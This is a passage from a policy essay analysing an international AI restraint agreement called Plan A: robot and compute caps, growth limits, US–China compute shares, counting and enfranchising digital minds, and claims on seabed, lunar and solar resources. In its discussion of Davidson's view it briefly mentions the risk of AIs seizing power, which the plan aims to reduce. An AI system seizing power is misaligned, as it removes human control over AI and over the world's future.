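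If an agreement freezes technology at the start, the follower gradually closes the technology gap and the two growth rates converge. But the leader grows faster in the meantime, so it ends up about 2.7 times as large as the follower and stays that way at least until land or energy runs short. If the agreement also requires states to publish their technology, and this lets the follower close half the gap each year, the leader ends up only about 20 percent larger.

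These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how fast copying would be after AGI, but they suggest that an agreement that froze technology without sharing it would preserve much of the leader's advantage. Plan A shares algorithms from the start, which makes it very hard for any state to do what Davidson says a leader would have to. It also limits growth directly with caps.

### What Plan A caps

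Plan A sets yearly caps on robots and compute in addition to its monitored industrial zones. In 2032, the caps allow the United States up to 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s (Nvidia chips from 2022).

Epoch AI puts the current ceiling on production at 500,000 humanoid robots a year. At that rate, the world would take 160 years to make 80 million. Working around the clock, those 80 million could put in as many hours as 350 million full-time workers. Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI literally bananas*, expects the world to have about 100 million H100-equivalents in 2030, a fiftieth of what the United States alone would have in 2032.

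Companies would still want more robots, so they would have to buy permits, which cost about $200,000 per robot in the scenario. That is nearly seven times the price of a robot if mass production lowers it to $30,000. A company might pay this anyway, because a robot that replaced $30-an-hour labour day and night would produce about $260,000 of value a year, more than the robot and permit would cost together.

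Accounts of the plan give two growth limits. The scenario's text limits growth in the total production of robots and compute to a factor of four a year. The interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox gives a limit of one doubling a year, which seems to apply to the economy as a whole, since the summary has output growing by about 85 percent a year by 2032 or 2033. The two limits are compatible because robots and chips start out as a very small part of the economy and can grow much faster than the steel and electricity they depend on.

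The stock of computing power follows a third path. In a footnote to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson quotes a supplement to Plan A in which the stock grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then 26 to 100 percent a year from 2034 to 2040. Over the decade it grows roughly ten-thousandfold.

A limit of fourfold growth each year is loose over the long run. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an economy using present methods could multiply its output by just under four in a year if labour were free and every plant ran every hour of the week, and by a little over two under more realistic assumptions. So unless technology improved a lot, the limit would only constrain states while robots were scaling up from almost nothing. In the supplement, the compute stock grows only about sixteenfold between 2034 and 2040, whereas fourfold growth each year would multiply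 it by about 4,000. Either the countries tighten the limit in those years or something else slows growth.

### When an equal limit keeps shares equal

An equal limit on growth preserves the balance of power only if both states grow at the limit. If North has twice as many robots as South and both quadruple their stock every year, the most the limit allows, North still has twice as many at the end. But if South has fewer factories and can only triple its stock each year while North quadruples its own, North's lead grows to nearly five to one after three years, even though neither state has broken the limit.

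The follower can also catch up if the leader can't or won't grow as fast as the limit allows. Whichever state grows more slowly, the ratio depends on what is holding that state back. A treaty that set the limit low enough to bind every state would keep the ratio closer to constant, but it would also sacrifice the most growth.

A limit on robots also leaves other equipment unrestricted. A state could put its spare output into power plants, ordinary machine tools or weapons. It could also build machines that do the work of robots but fall outside the treaty's definition, and negotiators would struggle to write a definition that covered a driverless excavator but not a dishwasher. If companies could buy permits across borders, those in rich states might buy up poor states' allowances. A state that refused to join could grow without restriction unless the members stopped it from buying robots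 and chips.

### Where to start counting

Even a growth limit that binds every state needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline largely determines the balance of power while the limit lasts.

The two most natural baselines are to let each state grow from what it has when the agreement begins, or to give each state an allowance in proportion to its population. The United States starts with about ten times as much compute as China, so a baseline of current stock would preserve that ratio. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so a per-person baseline would allow it about four times as much compute.

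For robots, the positions are partly reversed. China has more industrial robots than the United States, apparently more than four times as many, so a per-person rule would slightly reduce its lead. The United States would probably object to basing limits on current stock for robots but insist on it for chips, while China would want the opposite. They could trade one concession for the other, but it isn't clear how to value robots against chips.

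Each rule also creates its own incentives to cheat. If current stock sets the allowance, states have a reason to build as much compute as possible just before the count, and possibly to overstate what they have. Inspectors can catch overstatement fairly easily by asking to see the machines. Under a per-person rule, a state can hide some of its chips without reducing its allowance. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's verification can't be "trustless" for reasons like this, because each side has to trust the other's first declaration of compute. He adds that inspectors can establish whether a state has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rules as relative power changes.

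### Compute shares under Plan A

Relative power would change a great deal under Plan A. Davidson has the United States' share of the world's compute falling from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent by 2040, while China's rises from 8 to 20 percent and everyone else's from 12 to 45 percent. The American lead over China in compute would shrink from 10:1 to less than 2:1.

If the same limit had bound every state throughout, the United States would have kept 80% of compute, China 8% and everyone else 12%. If the split before the deal still holds in 2030, and total compute grows ten-thousandfold over the decade, then American compute multiplies by about 2.3 a year on average, Chinese compute by 2.75 and everyone else's by nearly 2.9. Chinese compute grows faster than American compute by less than half a doubling a year, which is enough to change the ratio between them almost sixfold over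 the decade.

This shift is partly a concession made to secure the agreement. Astral Codex Ten points out that China is losing the race and would therefore benefit from an enforced tie, which the planners count among the reasons it might sign. In Fearon's terms, the stronger state gives up some of its strength so that the weaker one has less to fear. Other countries also receive benefits for following the rules, including data centres on their own territory.

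Davidson objects to how much the United States would give up. China would nearly catch up on compute, and it would catch up on algorithms because companies must publish them. If the agreement then collapsed and a race began, China would be in a much stronger position to win than it is now, and might even be the favourite given its industrial advantage. He thinks a Chinese victory would probably put a single dictator in charge of the world, which he regards as the worst possible concentration of power.

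Plan A has a safeguard against the deal collapsing, which its designers call mutually assured compute destruction. Each side keeps its data centres, chip factories and robots where the other can destroy them. Countries also store some chips out of reach, in the same proportions as before the deal. If each side destroyed the other's exposed facilities, only the stored chips would survive, and the ratio of compute between them would go from about two to one back to the pre-deal ten to one.

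But this gives China a reason not to carry out the threat, since it would lose most of its economy and fall back to a tenth of American compute. The destruction would leave the United States relatively stronger, so China might also worry that an American government would not mind the agreement ending that way. Even then, China would keep what it had learned about algorithms and probably about making chips, so it would be better off in those respects than it is today.

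Davidson doesn't consider any of this decisive. He is sympathetic to Plan A as a whole, and thinks it would reduce the risk of AIs seizing power by much more than it would raise the chance of Chinese dominance. But he wants a version that does more to keep the present balance of power between the United States and China.

One alternative he proposes is to ban new chips and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software, mainly because he thinks this would make the pause more stable. If nobody built more chips, the ratio of compute would stay near ten to one for as long as the ban lasted. That would address his worry about China, but it would also remove one of China's main reasons to sign.

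## Growing populations of digital minds

A ban on new chips would hold each state's hardware steady, but the number of digital minds running on it could still change. Copying a digital mind, conscious or not, takes about as long as copying a large file. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) contrasts this with the nine months humans take to produce a baby. An owner can also delete a digital mind and immediately replace it with a fully trained copy of the newest version.

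### Hardware, size and speed

Because copies cost almost nothing, hardware and electricity set the limit:

number of minds = total compute ÷ (compute one mind needs at human speed × speed relative to a human)

Suppose a state has a million chips. A small mind needs one chip to think at human speed, and a large mind needs ten. The state could run a million small minds at human speed, 100,000 large ones, or a mix of the two.

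| Use of the million chips | Minds | Speed | Years of thinking per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small minds | 1,000,000 | human | 1,000,000 (small) |
| Fewer large minds | 100,000 | human | 100,000 (large) |
| Small minds, sped up | 20,000 | 50 times human | 1,000,000 (small) |
| Large minds, sped up | 2,000 | 50 times human | 100,000 (large) |

The table assumes that running a mind twice as fast takes twice the hardware. Shulman and Bostrom cite Robin Hanson's estimate that this roughly holds up to speeds well beyond human ones, after which doubling the speed takes more than twice the hardware.

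The same hardware can run populations of minds that differ 500-fold in size, and the largest isn't always the most useful. A million slow minds would be good at checking a million contracts, but twenty thousand fast ones would be better in a cyberattack, where each step depends on the last. Only large minds can help with problems that are too hard for small ones at any speed.

Forecasts of AI populations need to give a speed as well as a number. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human speed on 6 percent of its compute. That is as much thinking as 50 million AIs could do at human speed. Using all of its compute this way, the company could do as much thinking as about 830 million AIs at human speed.

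Electricity is the other limit. Data centres could use 12 percent of American electricity by 2030, according to a projection cited by the blog Strange Loop Canon. If AI took 40 percent of that, the blog estimates, that would be enough power to run about 44 million H100s continuously, or perhaps half as many in practice. Plan A's American cap for 2032 is equal to 5 billion H100s, and running that many would take more than five times the electricity the country now uses. Newer chips do more work per watt, but a state that can't build power plants quickly would still struggle to reach its cap.

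### What to count

Even for one company's chips, estimates of the population differ by a factor of about 800. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* looked at the hardware OpenAI used to serve customers in 2025, equal to about 480,000 H100s. Dividing its computing power by a common estimate for the human brain gives about 100,000 workers. Dividing the amount of text GPT-5 produced by the amount a person thinks through in a working day gives 80 million. A third method, based on how much text GPT-5 needs to finish a software task that takes a person an hour, gives between 2.4 million and 24 million.

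Epoch AI combined the two text-based methods into a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. These workers can do only the tasks that the AI can already do, so they could not yet replace 7 million people.

If AI in 2032 needed as much hardware per worker as GPT-5 did, the American cap under Plan A would allow about 1 billion workers by the brain method, 73 billion by Epoch AI's median, and over 800 billion by the method that gave 80 million. The highest estimate is about 800 times the lowest, so a treaty that capped "digital workers" without defining them would leave negotiators arguing over how to count them.

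Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on the best models, or billions on efficient open models. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2025) estimates hundreds of millions of digital minds by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's range for the best models is similar to Shiller's estimate although the dates are more than twenty years apart, probably because Epoch AI counts running agents and Shiller counts minds.

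Total compute is a better measure than a head count, because it doesn't change when a state splits one large mind into ten small ones. But it misses gains in software efficiency. If North and South have the same chips but North's software needs half as much compute per mind, North can run twice as many minds. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Some of that probably comes from cheaper hardware, so the same chips would not run thirteen times as many minds each year. But even a threefold yearly gain would multiply a state's population of digital minds by nine in two years, shifting power without any new chips.

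The most informative measure for comparing states would be how much skilled human work each state's digital minds could do in a day. BlueDot's *Counting AGIs* uses a unit of this kind when it says that 100 million AGIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce. But this measure is also the hardest to check, since it depends on software that a rival may not want to show. *Counting AGIs* estimates the population in five ways, including one based on the human brain and one based on what chips can do, because there is no agreed way to convert chips into workers.

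### How fast Plan A's population grows

Plan A's designers assume that the AI population doubles once or twice a year during the 2030s. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo reasons that AI stays at the level of top human experts, so each AI is like a person who is cheaper and works faster, and the population grows as fast as factories can make chips and robots. By comparison, the human population grows by less than 1 percent a year.

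His assumption roughly fits the supplement to Plan A that Davidson quotes. Compute there grows fivefold a year in the early 2030s, which is a little over two doublings, and from 2034 the stock at most doubles each year. The population of digital minds would grow at these rates only if each mind kept needing the same amount of compute. If software also became twice as efficient every year, the population would gain another doubling a year.

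At these rates, digital minds would soon outnumber people. Starting from 100 million, which is within Epoch AI's range for 2027, their population would pass 8 billion in a little over six years at one doubling a year, or a little over three years at two doublings a year. Kokotajlo expects the economic effect to be small at first, because the new workers would be a small part of the labour force. Once they outnumbered people, the whole economy would grow at about the rate of the digital population. In the scenario, states adopt their caps on growth because they find this destabilising.

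The difference between doubling once and twice a year matters a great deal between rival states. If North and South start with equal digital populations, and North's doubles twice a year while South's doubles once, North has 32 times as many minds after five years.

### Labour and military strength

In the production function used earlier, with α at a third, a 32-fold lead in digital minds would give North only about ten times the output from the same machines. The gain would be smaller still if North had plenty of chips but few robots, because its digital minds could only do desk work, and factories and building sites would still be short of manual workers. Epoch AI estimates that companies made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, and at that rate would reach the ceiling of 500,000 a year in about two and a half years.

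Those occupations matter in war, however, and a state could reassign digital workers between them quickly. A human conscript needs months of training, but a government that had trained one excellent cyber-operator could shut down ten million digital accountants and run ten million copies of the operator on the same chips, perhaps within hours. A civilian digital population is therefore a form of latent power, and inspectors could not detect the switch to military work by counting chips.

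Digital populations might also make conquest more profitable. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively argues that killing a country's people destroys its economy, whereas hacking or replacing its digital minds leaves the hardware intact and gives the attacker its output. The paper adds that groups of digital minds willing to lose individual members, as long as the group recovered, could have an advantage in battle.

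By Powell's condition for war, this would make smaller shifts in power dangerous. If an attacker could seize a digital economy while destroying only 2 percent of its value, a rise of just over two percentage points in one side's chance of winning would meet the condition. When war destroys a tenth of the value, the rise has to be about eleven points. The threat of nuclear retaliation would raise the expected destruction, so this applies mostly to attacks that a victim couldn't trace or wouldn't answer with nuclear weapons. Bostrom and Shulman think it is unclear whether tracing cyberattacks will become easier or harder.

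### Votes, incomes and shares of the future

A larger population of digital minds gives a state more workers, whether or not anyone regards them as persons. It can also give the state more political weight, but only if other parties accept that digital minds count.

Shulman and Bostrom consider what would follow if digital minds did count morally. They call a being a super-beneficiary if it gets far more well-being from a given amount of resources than a human can. Digital minds might qualify because they need few resources to stay alive, because they can live many subjective years in one calendar year, or because engineers could design them to feel more pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom also list fast reproduction, which would cause most of the political problems.

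Ordinary principles of equal treatment make it hard to share resources with digital minds, even without utilitarianism, which would tell humanity to hand over everything. Suppose a country of 100 million people pays each of them a basic income of $20,000 a year, for a total of $2 trillion. If 900 million digital citizens gain the same right and the budget stays the same, everyone gets $2,000, which may be plenty for a digital mind but is far too little for a person. Economic growth doesn't solve the problem if the digital population grows equally fast. Dividing the money by need is no better for people. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, a fund that tried to provide as many months of life as possible would spend nearly all of its money on digital minds.

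Bostrom and Shulman write that once someone can mass-produce digital minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Without either measure, whoever owned the most chips in a state could choose its government, and a rival state might worry about which faction that would be.

The danger between states is greatest if a pause gives each person an equal share of something. Suppose North and South each have a billion people, and the universe is divided into equal personal shares, as in MacAskill's idea. If every mind gets a share and North creates 3 billion digital citizens, North increases its portion of the total from 50 percent to 80 percent without attacking anyone or taking territory. A state that wanted to maximise its claim would create the smallest, cheapest minds that qualified and push for a broad definition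 of a mind.

That definition is hard to settle. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy might be a new person or just another instance of the original. If a million identical copies are one person, they deserve one vote, but each copy becomes slightly different as soon as it has its own experiences. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* objects that the whole approach is too conservative and too anthropomorphic, because it adapts something like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to beings its categories may not fit. That may well be right in the long run, but a restraint agreement would probably start from seats, votes and shares, since states already divide influence that way. Negotiators would then have to choose some unit, even if it fitted badly.

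*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom confuse the claim that a single digital mind may benefit more from resources than a single human with the claim that many digital minds together may outweigh humans because there are more of them. This seems right, since the ability to reproduce doesn't make any individual benefit more from resources. But numbers alone could shift power between states. A state could gain most of the seats in an assembly that allocates them by population, even if its digital citizens benefited no more from resources than anyone else.

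Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise between people and digital minds. If super-beneficiaries got 99.99 percent of all resources and humans got 0.01 percent, the outcome would be nearly ideal by a utilitarian standard. By an ordinary human standard, it would be at least 90 percent as good as humans having everything, given how rich the future could be. The compromise helps less with rivalry between states, because it doesn't settle which states' digital minds would receive the 99.99 percent.

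### Lebanon and the three-fifths clause

People have divided power by population before, and have fought over who counts.

Lebanon's 1932 census, held under French rule, found that Christians were slightly more than half of the population. When the country became independent in 1943, its leaders agreed informally that the president would be a Maronite Christian and the prime minister a Sunni Muslim, and by convention the speaker of parliament was a Shia Muslim. Christians received six parliamentary seats for every five Muslims received. The state has never held another official census, partly because any new result would threaten the bargain. By the 1970s most observers thought that Muslims were the majority. A civil war began in 1975, and the 1989 agreement that helped to end it divided the seats equally between Christians and Muslims and moved powers from the president to the cabinet.

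The arrangement lasted for over three decades, so a fixed allotment can keep the peace for some time after the population figures it was based on have changed. It also gave the favoured side a reason to prevent a new count. Even the first count was disputed, because it included emigrants, many of whom were Christian. Population was only one cause of the war, along with armed Palestinian groups, foreign intervention and inequality between regions.

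Digital populations would change far faster than Lebanon's did. Suppose Lebanon's Christian share fell from 51 to 40 percent in the four decades before the war, which is a guess because no census was taken in that time. If North's digital population doubled twice a year and South's doubled once, the same shift in relative numbers would take about eight months. Lebanon's communities also couldn't create new members at will, and they shared a state, whereas rivals in a pause would have no common government to revise a power-sharing formula.

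The American example shows how a state can gain power from people who have no say. At the 1787 Constitutional Convention, southern delegates wanted enslaved people, who could not vote, to count fully when Congress allotted seats in the House of Representatives. Many northern delegates wanted them not to count at all. The compromise counted three fifths of them. After the first census, the southern states held 47 of the 105 seats. If only free people had counted, the South would have held 33 at the same number of people per seat. Each state's votes for president also depended on its seats in Congress, so the clause gave slaveholders more influence over presidential elections too.

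The US Constitution's Three-Fifths Clause counted three-fifths of a state's enslaved people when allocating House seats, although they could not vote. A state in a pause could similarly count its digital minds as citizens in an international assembly while denying them votes at home, so its rivals should ask who casts the votes as well as how many minds exist. The clause used the same count to divide direct federal taxes among the states, but Congress rarely imposed such taxes, so slaveholding states mostly received the seats without paying for them. A treaty could adopt the principle and collect the money, so that a state claiming more weight for its digital minds also paid more towards inspectors and joint projects.

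The comparison has serious limits. The enslaved population doubled about every 28 years between 1790 and 1860, which gave free states time to grow through immigration and births, and the North kept its majority in the House. Enslaved people's interests were also directly opposed to those of the men who used their numbers to gain representation. Engineers might instead create digital minds that sincerely support the state that made them, which would make it much harder to tell whether their votes were their own.

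### Four rules

A restraint agreement could try to control digital populations in four main ways.

| Rule | Effect on labour and military strength | Effect on political weight | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap the number of minds | Weak, because states can run larger or faster minds | Strong, if states agree what one mind is | Merge many minds into one |
| Cap compute | Strong at first, weaker as software improves | Weak, because the same chips can run many tiny minds | Improve efficiency |
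| Fix each state's political weight | None | Strong | Ignore the assembly and use force |
| Require creators to endow each new mind | Weak if minds earn a lot | Moderate, because voters cost money | Be rich |

Among limits on digital minds, a cap on their number does the least to preserve the balance of power between states. If North and South may each have 100 million minds, but North can afford to run its minds at 50 times human speed and South only at human speed, North's minds will do 50 times as much thinking even though both states comply with the cap.

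Shulman and Bostrom suggest an endowment rule, under which anyone creating a new mind might first have to post a bond large enough to meet its needs. This would protect welfare budgets and discourage companies from creating minds they couldn't support. It would hardly slow a rich economy, since a mind that earned $50,000 a year beyond its running costs would cover a $10,000 bond in about ten weeks. A poor state that couldn't raise the first $10,000 would fall further behind.

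Shulman and Bostrom also suggest making people share their voting power with any copies they create. Someone who made 999 copies would then have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy. The equivalent for states is to give each one a fixed number of seats in the assembly, shared among its human and digital citizens. A state that created another billion minds would not gain voting power there.

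A treaty could combine fixed political weights with a cap on compute. The cap would limit most of the labour and military gain from digital minds, and fixed weights would remove the incentive to mass-produce voters. Neither measure depends on deciding what counts as a single mind. But the cap would need tightening as software improved, and the weights would become outdated, as Lebanon's did. If North became ten times as strong as South but still had half the votes, it would have a strong reason to demand a new formula or leave. States could revise the weights at set intervals according to the number of human citizens, which no government can double in a year. That would limit manipulation, but billions of digital minds would not count towards their state's weight.

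### Whether states may limit reproduction

Many people think governments have no right to decide how many children their citizens have. If digital minds matter morally as much as people do, limiting their numbers seems wrong for the same reason. Shulman and Bostrom take this concern seriously and propose a principle of substrate non-discrimination, under which two beings that function alike and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they are made of cells or silicon. They also warn that people once used arguments for privileging their own group to justify oppressing other people and abusing animals.

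They reply by imagining humans with the same powers. If people could put garden debris into a biochemical reactor and get a baby every few minutes, societies would surely limit how many babies each person made, because a few enthusiasts could otherwise bankrupt any welfare system. Parents might have to post a bond or get a permit. If such limits would be acceptable for humans, applying them to digital minds is not discrimination.

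This seems sufficient to justify some limits, though perhaps not all those a pause would need. The example concerns parents who create children they can't support, whereas a pause might forbid a digital mind from making a copy it could easily support, because its country had reached a quota and another country was nervous. Preventing a war would be a weighty justification for the quota, but the quota would still restrict the mind because of a rivalry it may have had no part in. This objection is strongest when a mind wants to copy itself. In most cases, though, a company or government would make the copies, and it couldn't claim reproductive liberty because it isn't a parent.

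Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to reduce the incentive to make them. This would penalize the copies for an offence that someone else committed before they existed. Fining the creator and giving the copies a share of the creator's votes would avoid most of this unfairness.

Some moral views hold that creating happy lives is good in itself, so limiting the number of digital minds is a loss even if nobody already alive suffers from it. On these views, the loss from a pause of a century or so would be small if the pause made a much longer and more populous future more likely. The loss is larger on views that give existing people a special claim to benefits from digital workers, such as cures, that would arrive too late for them.

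Caps could also harm the minds that already exist. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to lead owners to erase "obsolete" minds and replace them with more productive ones, even without a treaty. A cap would increase the pressure, since the owner of an older mind couldn't buy more hardware for a newer one. An agreement could require owners to store minds they stop running, which takes far less hardware than running them. Storage would let a mind resume its life after the pause, but it would also give states a reserve of minds to run as soon as they had spare chips.

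## Taking new resources on Earth and in space

Factories and digital minds need energy, materials and physical space, so each state's resources eventually limit its output. Better technology usually raises that limit. For example, a cloudy country can design more efficient solar panels instead of acquiring a neighbour's desert. If a restraint agreement freezes technology, a state can raise its limit only by acquiring more land, energy or minerals.

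The history of nitrate shows how much a freeze on technology could affect the value of a seized resource. In the nineteenth century, most of the world's nitrate came from the desert on the Pacific coast of South America. Farmers needed it for fertiliser and armies for explosives. Chile seized that desert from Bolivia and Peru in a war that began in 1879, and for decades nitrate taxes brought in close to half of its government's revenue. In 1913 a German factory began making a substitute from nitrogen in the air, and within a generation Chile had lost most of its market. If the world had frozen technology in 1880, Chile might still have its advantage.

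Unclaimed resources can also keep a slower-growing state from catching up, as it eventually would if each state had its own ceiling. In the earlier example, North grew by 3 percent a year and South by 2, and they ended up equal because each could reach 1,000 times its starting size. Suppose instead that they grow at those rates into one common pool, with room for the same total of 2,000 times a state's starting output, and each keeps whatever it reaches first. When the pool runs out after about 250 years, North holds about 92 percent of it and South has no room left to grow.

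### Claiming, occupying, using and using up

A state's claim to a resource only asserts ownership, and other states can ignore it, freeze it or bargain it away. Once a state occupies the resource by putting people or machines there, nobody else can use it without a confrontation. The occupier can leave, but it may not want to. The United States has leased Guantánamo Bay from Cuba since 1903 under terms that let it stay until both governments agree to end the lease. It remains there although Cuba's government has wanted it to leave for more than sixty years.

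A state can use a renewable resource, such as sunlight, without using it up. If it takes down its solar panels, the next user gets as much sun as before. But once a state has used up an ore deposit, it can't give the ore back.

A long reflection is meant to protect later generations' choices, so its advocates should worry most about resources that states use up. For relative power, it matters much less whether a state uses up a resource or only uses it for a while. Suppose North covers a patch of ocean with solar panels for twenty years, builds robots with the power, and then removes every panel. The sunlight is available to everyone again, but North still has the robots.

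### Deserts, the high seas and Antarctica

Almost all dry land already belongs to some state, so the easiest new resource to take is land that its owner has never used. Algeria or Australia could cover its deserts with solar panels without breaking any law or taking anything from anyone. A rich, cloudy state could rent desert from a poor, sunny one. But if the tenant's panels were worth more than the host's economy, the host might struggle to evict it, as Cuba has struggled to evict the United States from Guantánamo Bay.

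The largest unowned source of energy on Earth is the sunlight that falls on the high seas, the waters beyond any country's 200-mile zone. They cover about 45 percent of the planet's surface, while all land covers 29 percent. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea forbids states to claim the high seas but leaves every state free to build installations there. A state that covered a tenth of the high seas with floating panels would collect sunlight from an area more than twice the size of the United States. Nobody has built anything like this, and storms might make it impractical. A newer treaty on life in the high seas, in force since January 2026, requires its members to assess the environmental effects of such projects but leaves the final decision to the state behind the project.

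The law is stricter about minerals on the deep seabed, which the convention calls the common heritage of mankind. States and companies need a contract from the International Seabed Authority. For fields of nodules (potato-sized lumps rich in nickel and cobalt), an applicant from a rich country has to propose an area large enough for two mines of equal value, and the Authority chooses which half to set aside for developing countries or its own mining arm. The applicant knows the seabed better than the Authority does, but it can't profit from hiding which half is better. States could apply the same rule to asteroids during a pause.

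The International Seabed Authority has issued about thirty contracts for exploration and none for mining, and states had not agreed on mining rules when its 2025 session ended. The United States never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 American law, and a Canadian company's American subsidiary applied for permits within days. In January 2026 the US ocean agency adopted rules that let companies apply to explore and to mine at the same time. Nodules grow by a few millimetres in a million years, so mining them uses them up.

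Antarctica is the closest precedent for a deliberative pause. Seven states claim parts of it, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlap. Under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, in force since 1961, nothing a state does there while the treaty lasts can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no state can make a new claim or enlarge an old one. This removes much of the reason to race to build bases. Members may also inspect each other's stations at any time. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted these terms at the height of the Cold War, and the claims are still frozen in 2026.

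The treaty froze territorial claims but did not ban mining, so members agreed a separate ban in 1991. That ban has no expiry date, but from 2048 any of the treaty's voting members can call a conference to review it. States have kept these promises while there was hardly any money to be made in Antarctica, but keeping them would be much harder if robots could mine under two kilometres of ice.

### Orbit and the Moon

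Autonomy Global's *Space Is No Longer a Sanctuary* reports that the American company SpaceX has about 10,000 Starlink satellites in low orbit and that China has authorisations for more than 25,000 satellites. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that registers satellite frequencies, generally gives priority to whoever files first. The operator of a large constellation must launch a tenth of its satellites within two years of a set date, half within five years and all within seven, or lose part of its entitlement. These deadlines stop companies from hoarding frequencies, but a state that paused its launches would lose its place to one that didn't, so a restraint agreement would have to suspend them.

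The main law governing outer space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Its Article II bars any state from appropriating outer space, including the Moon, by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Lawyers disagree about whether this covers extracted ice or metal. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own what they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have similar laws. Russia has objected to these laws. Defenders compare extraction to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch although nobody owns the water. An obvious weakness of this comparison is that the ice in lunar craters doesn't reproduce as fish do.

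The American reading has been gaining support through the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring space. By autumn 2026, NASA (2026) counted 77 signatories. They promise to explore peacefully and openly and to avoid interfering with each other, and they accept that extracting resources is not in itself appropriation. They may also declare temporary safety zones around their operations. Near the lunar south pole, a few ridges get sunlight almost all the time and lie close to craters that probably hold ice. A state that built first on such a ridge and declared a safety zone would hold the ridge in practice without claiming it. NASA says Trump has told it to build a Moon base. China and Russia, which have not signed the Accords, plan a base of their own.

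Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won’t Save Us From Ourselves*, call the treaty "deeply aspirational" and note that it gives scientific research no priority over other uses, since both are entitled only to "due regard". A UN working group has spent several years drafting principles on space resources to fill some of the gaps. According to Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025), delegates still disagreed in 2025 about how to share benefits and license companies. The *Updated Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities* from UNOOSA, the UN's space office, lists subjects on which the group seems to share a general understanding, but that agreement covers little more than the headings.

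The United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* (2026) set early September 2026 as the date for circulating a consolidated draft. It also allowed for up to six more meetings, starting on 24 September, before the next annual session. Any finished text would only make recommendations. The Secure World Foundation, a space policy organisation, reports that the parent committee got stuck in 2026 on whether its documents could use the phrase "developing countries", which the United States rejected and China wanted to keep.

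Companies may reach these resources before governments do. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), a Cambridge paper, compares today's space firms to the East India Companies, which exploited vague law and blurred the line between public and private power. The British company began as a trading venture and ended up ruling much of India. The Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for its companies' activities in space, so a restraint agreement could hold governments accountable for what their companies do there, as long as the governments were still more powerful than the companies.

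### The Sun

The resources on Earth and the Moon are tiny compared with sunlight. The Sun emits about 2 billion times as much energy as the Earth receives. A state that captured a millionth of the Sun's output would have about 2,000 times the Earth's sunlight, which is more than 10 million times the energy humanity now uses. Collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun would have to cover about 280 billion square kilometres to capture this much. If they were a millimetre thick, a single asteroid 80 kilometres across could supply the material.

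Most of that energy would have to be used in space. If a state beamed down even 1 percent as much power as the Earth gets from the Sun, it would heat the planet nearly as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The new resources would therefore support factories, digital minds and weapons in space, where most inspectors could not reach them.

Davidson's Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest describes taking resources in space as a second route to dominance, separate from accelerating growth on Earth. A country with a temporary lead in technology, wealth or arms could take over the solar system's unclaimed resources without attacking anyone, which would give it more than 99.9 percent of all resources in the solar system. It might then be strong enough to secure the resources beyond the solar system too.

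Davidson isn't sure that the leader would get such a disproportionate share. A country with 60 percent of world output might seize only 60 percent of the resources in space, especially if its rivals foresaw the result and resisted. But he argues that even a proportional grab would matter, because it could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose the United States reached 90 percent of world output by inventing things first. Other countries would catch up once technology reached its limits, unless the United States had meanwhile taken 90 percent of the solar system and left them without the resources to do so. Davidson imagines technology reaching its limits only in the far future, but a pause that froze technology would create the same situation at once.

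Davidson suggests that the leader might win its rivals' consent by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty, but this runs into Fearon's commitment problem. He also deliberately leaves out military intervention. This omission is important because a nuclear power that saw a rival building such collectors would have a strong reason to attack them early, when a few missiles might be enough.

### What a year's head start is worth

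The Effective Altruism Forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that the race for the Sun would strongly favour whoever started first. Solar collectors would power the mining that supplies the next collectors, so the project would start slowly and then accelerate sharply. In a 2013 plan for dismantling the planet Mercury, 99 percent of the material comes in the last four of 31 years of mining, which implies the operation roughly triples every year near the end. A rival that started a year later would have about a third as much when the material ran out, a split of about 76 to 24.

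The post also estimates that a state's collectors would multiply about eighty-fold in the four years after the first launch, so if that state had invested $500 million, a rival would then need to spend $40 billion to catch up. Rivals could also put their collectors closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's, which might start a race inwards until the equipment overheated.

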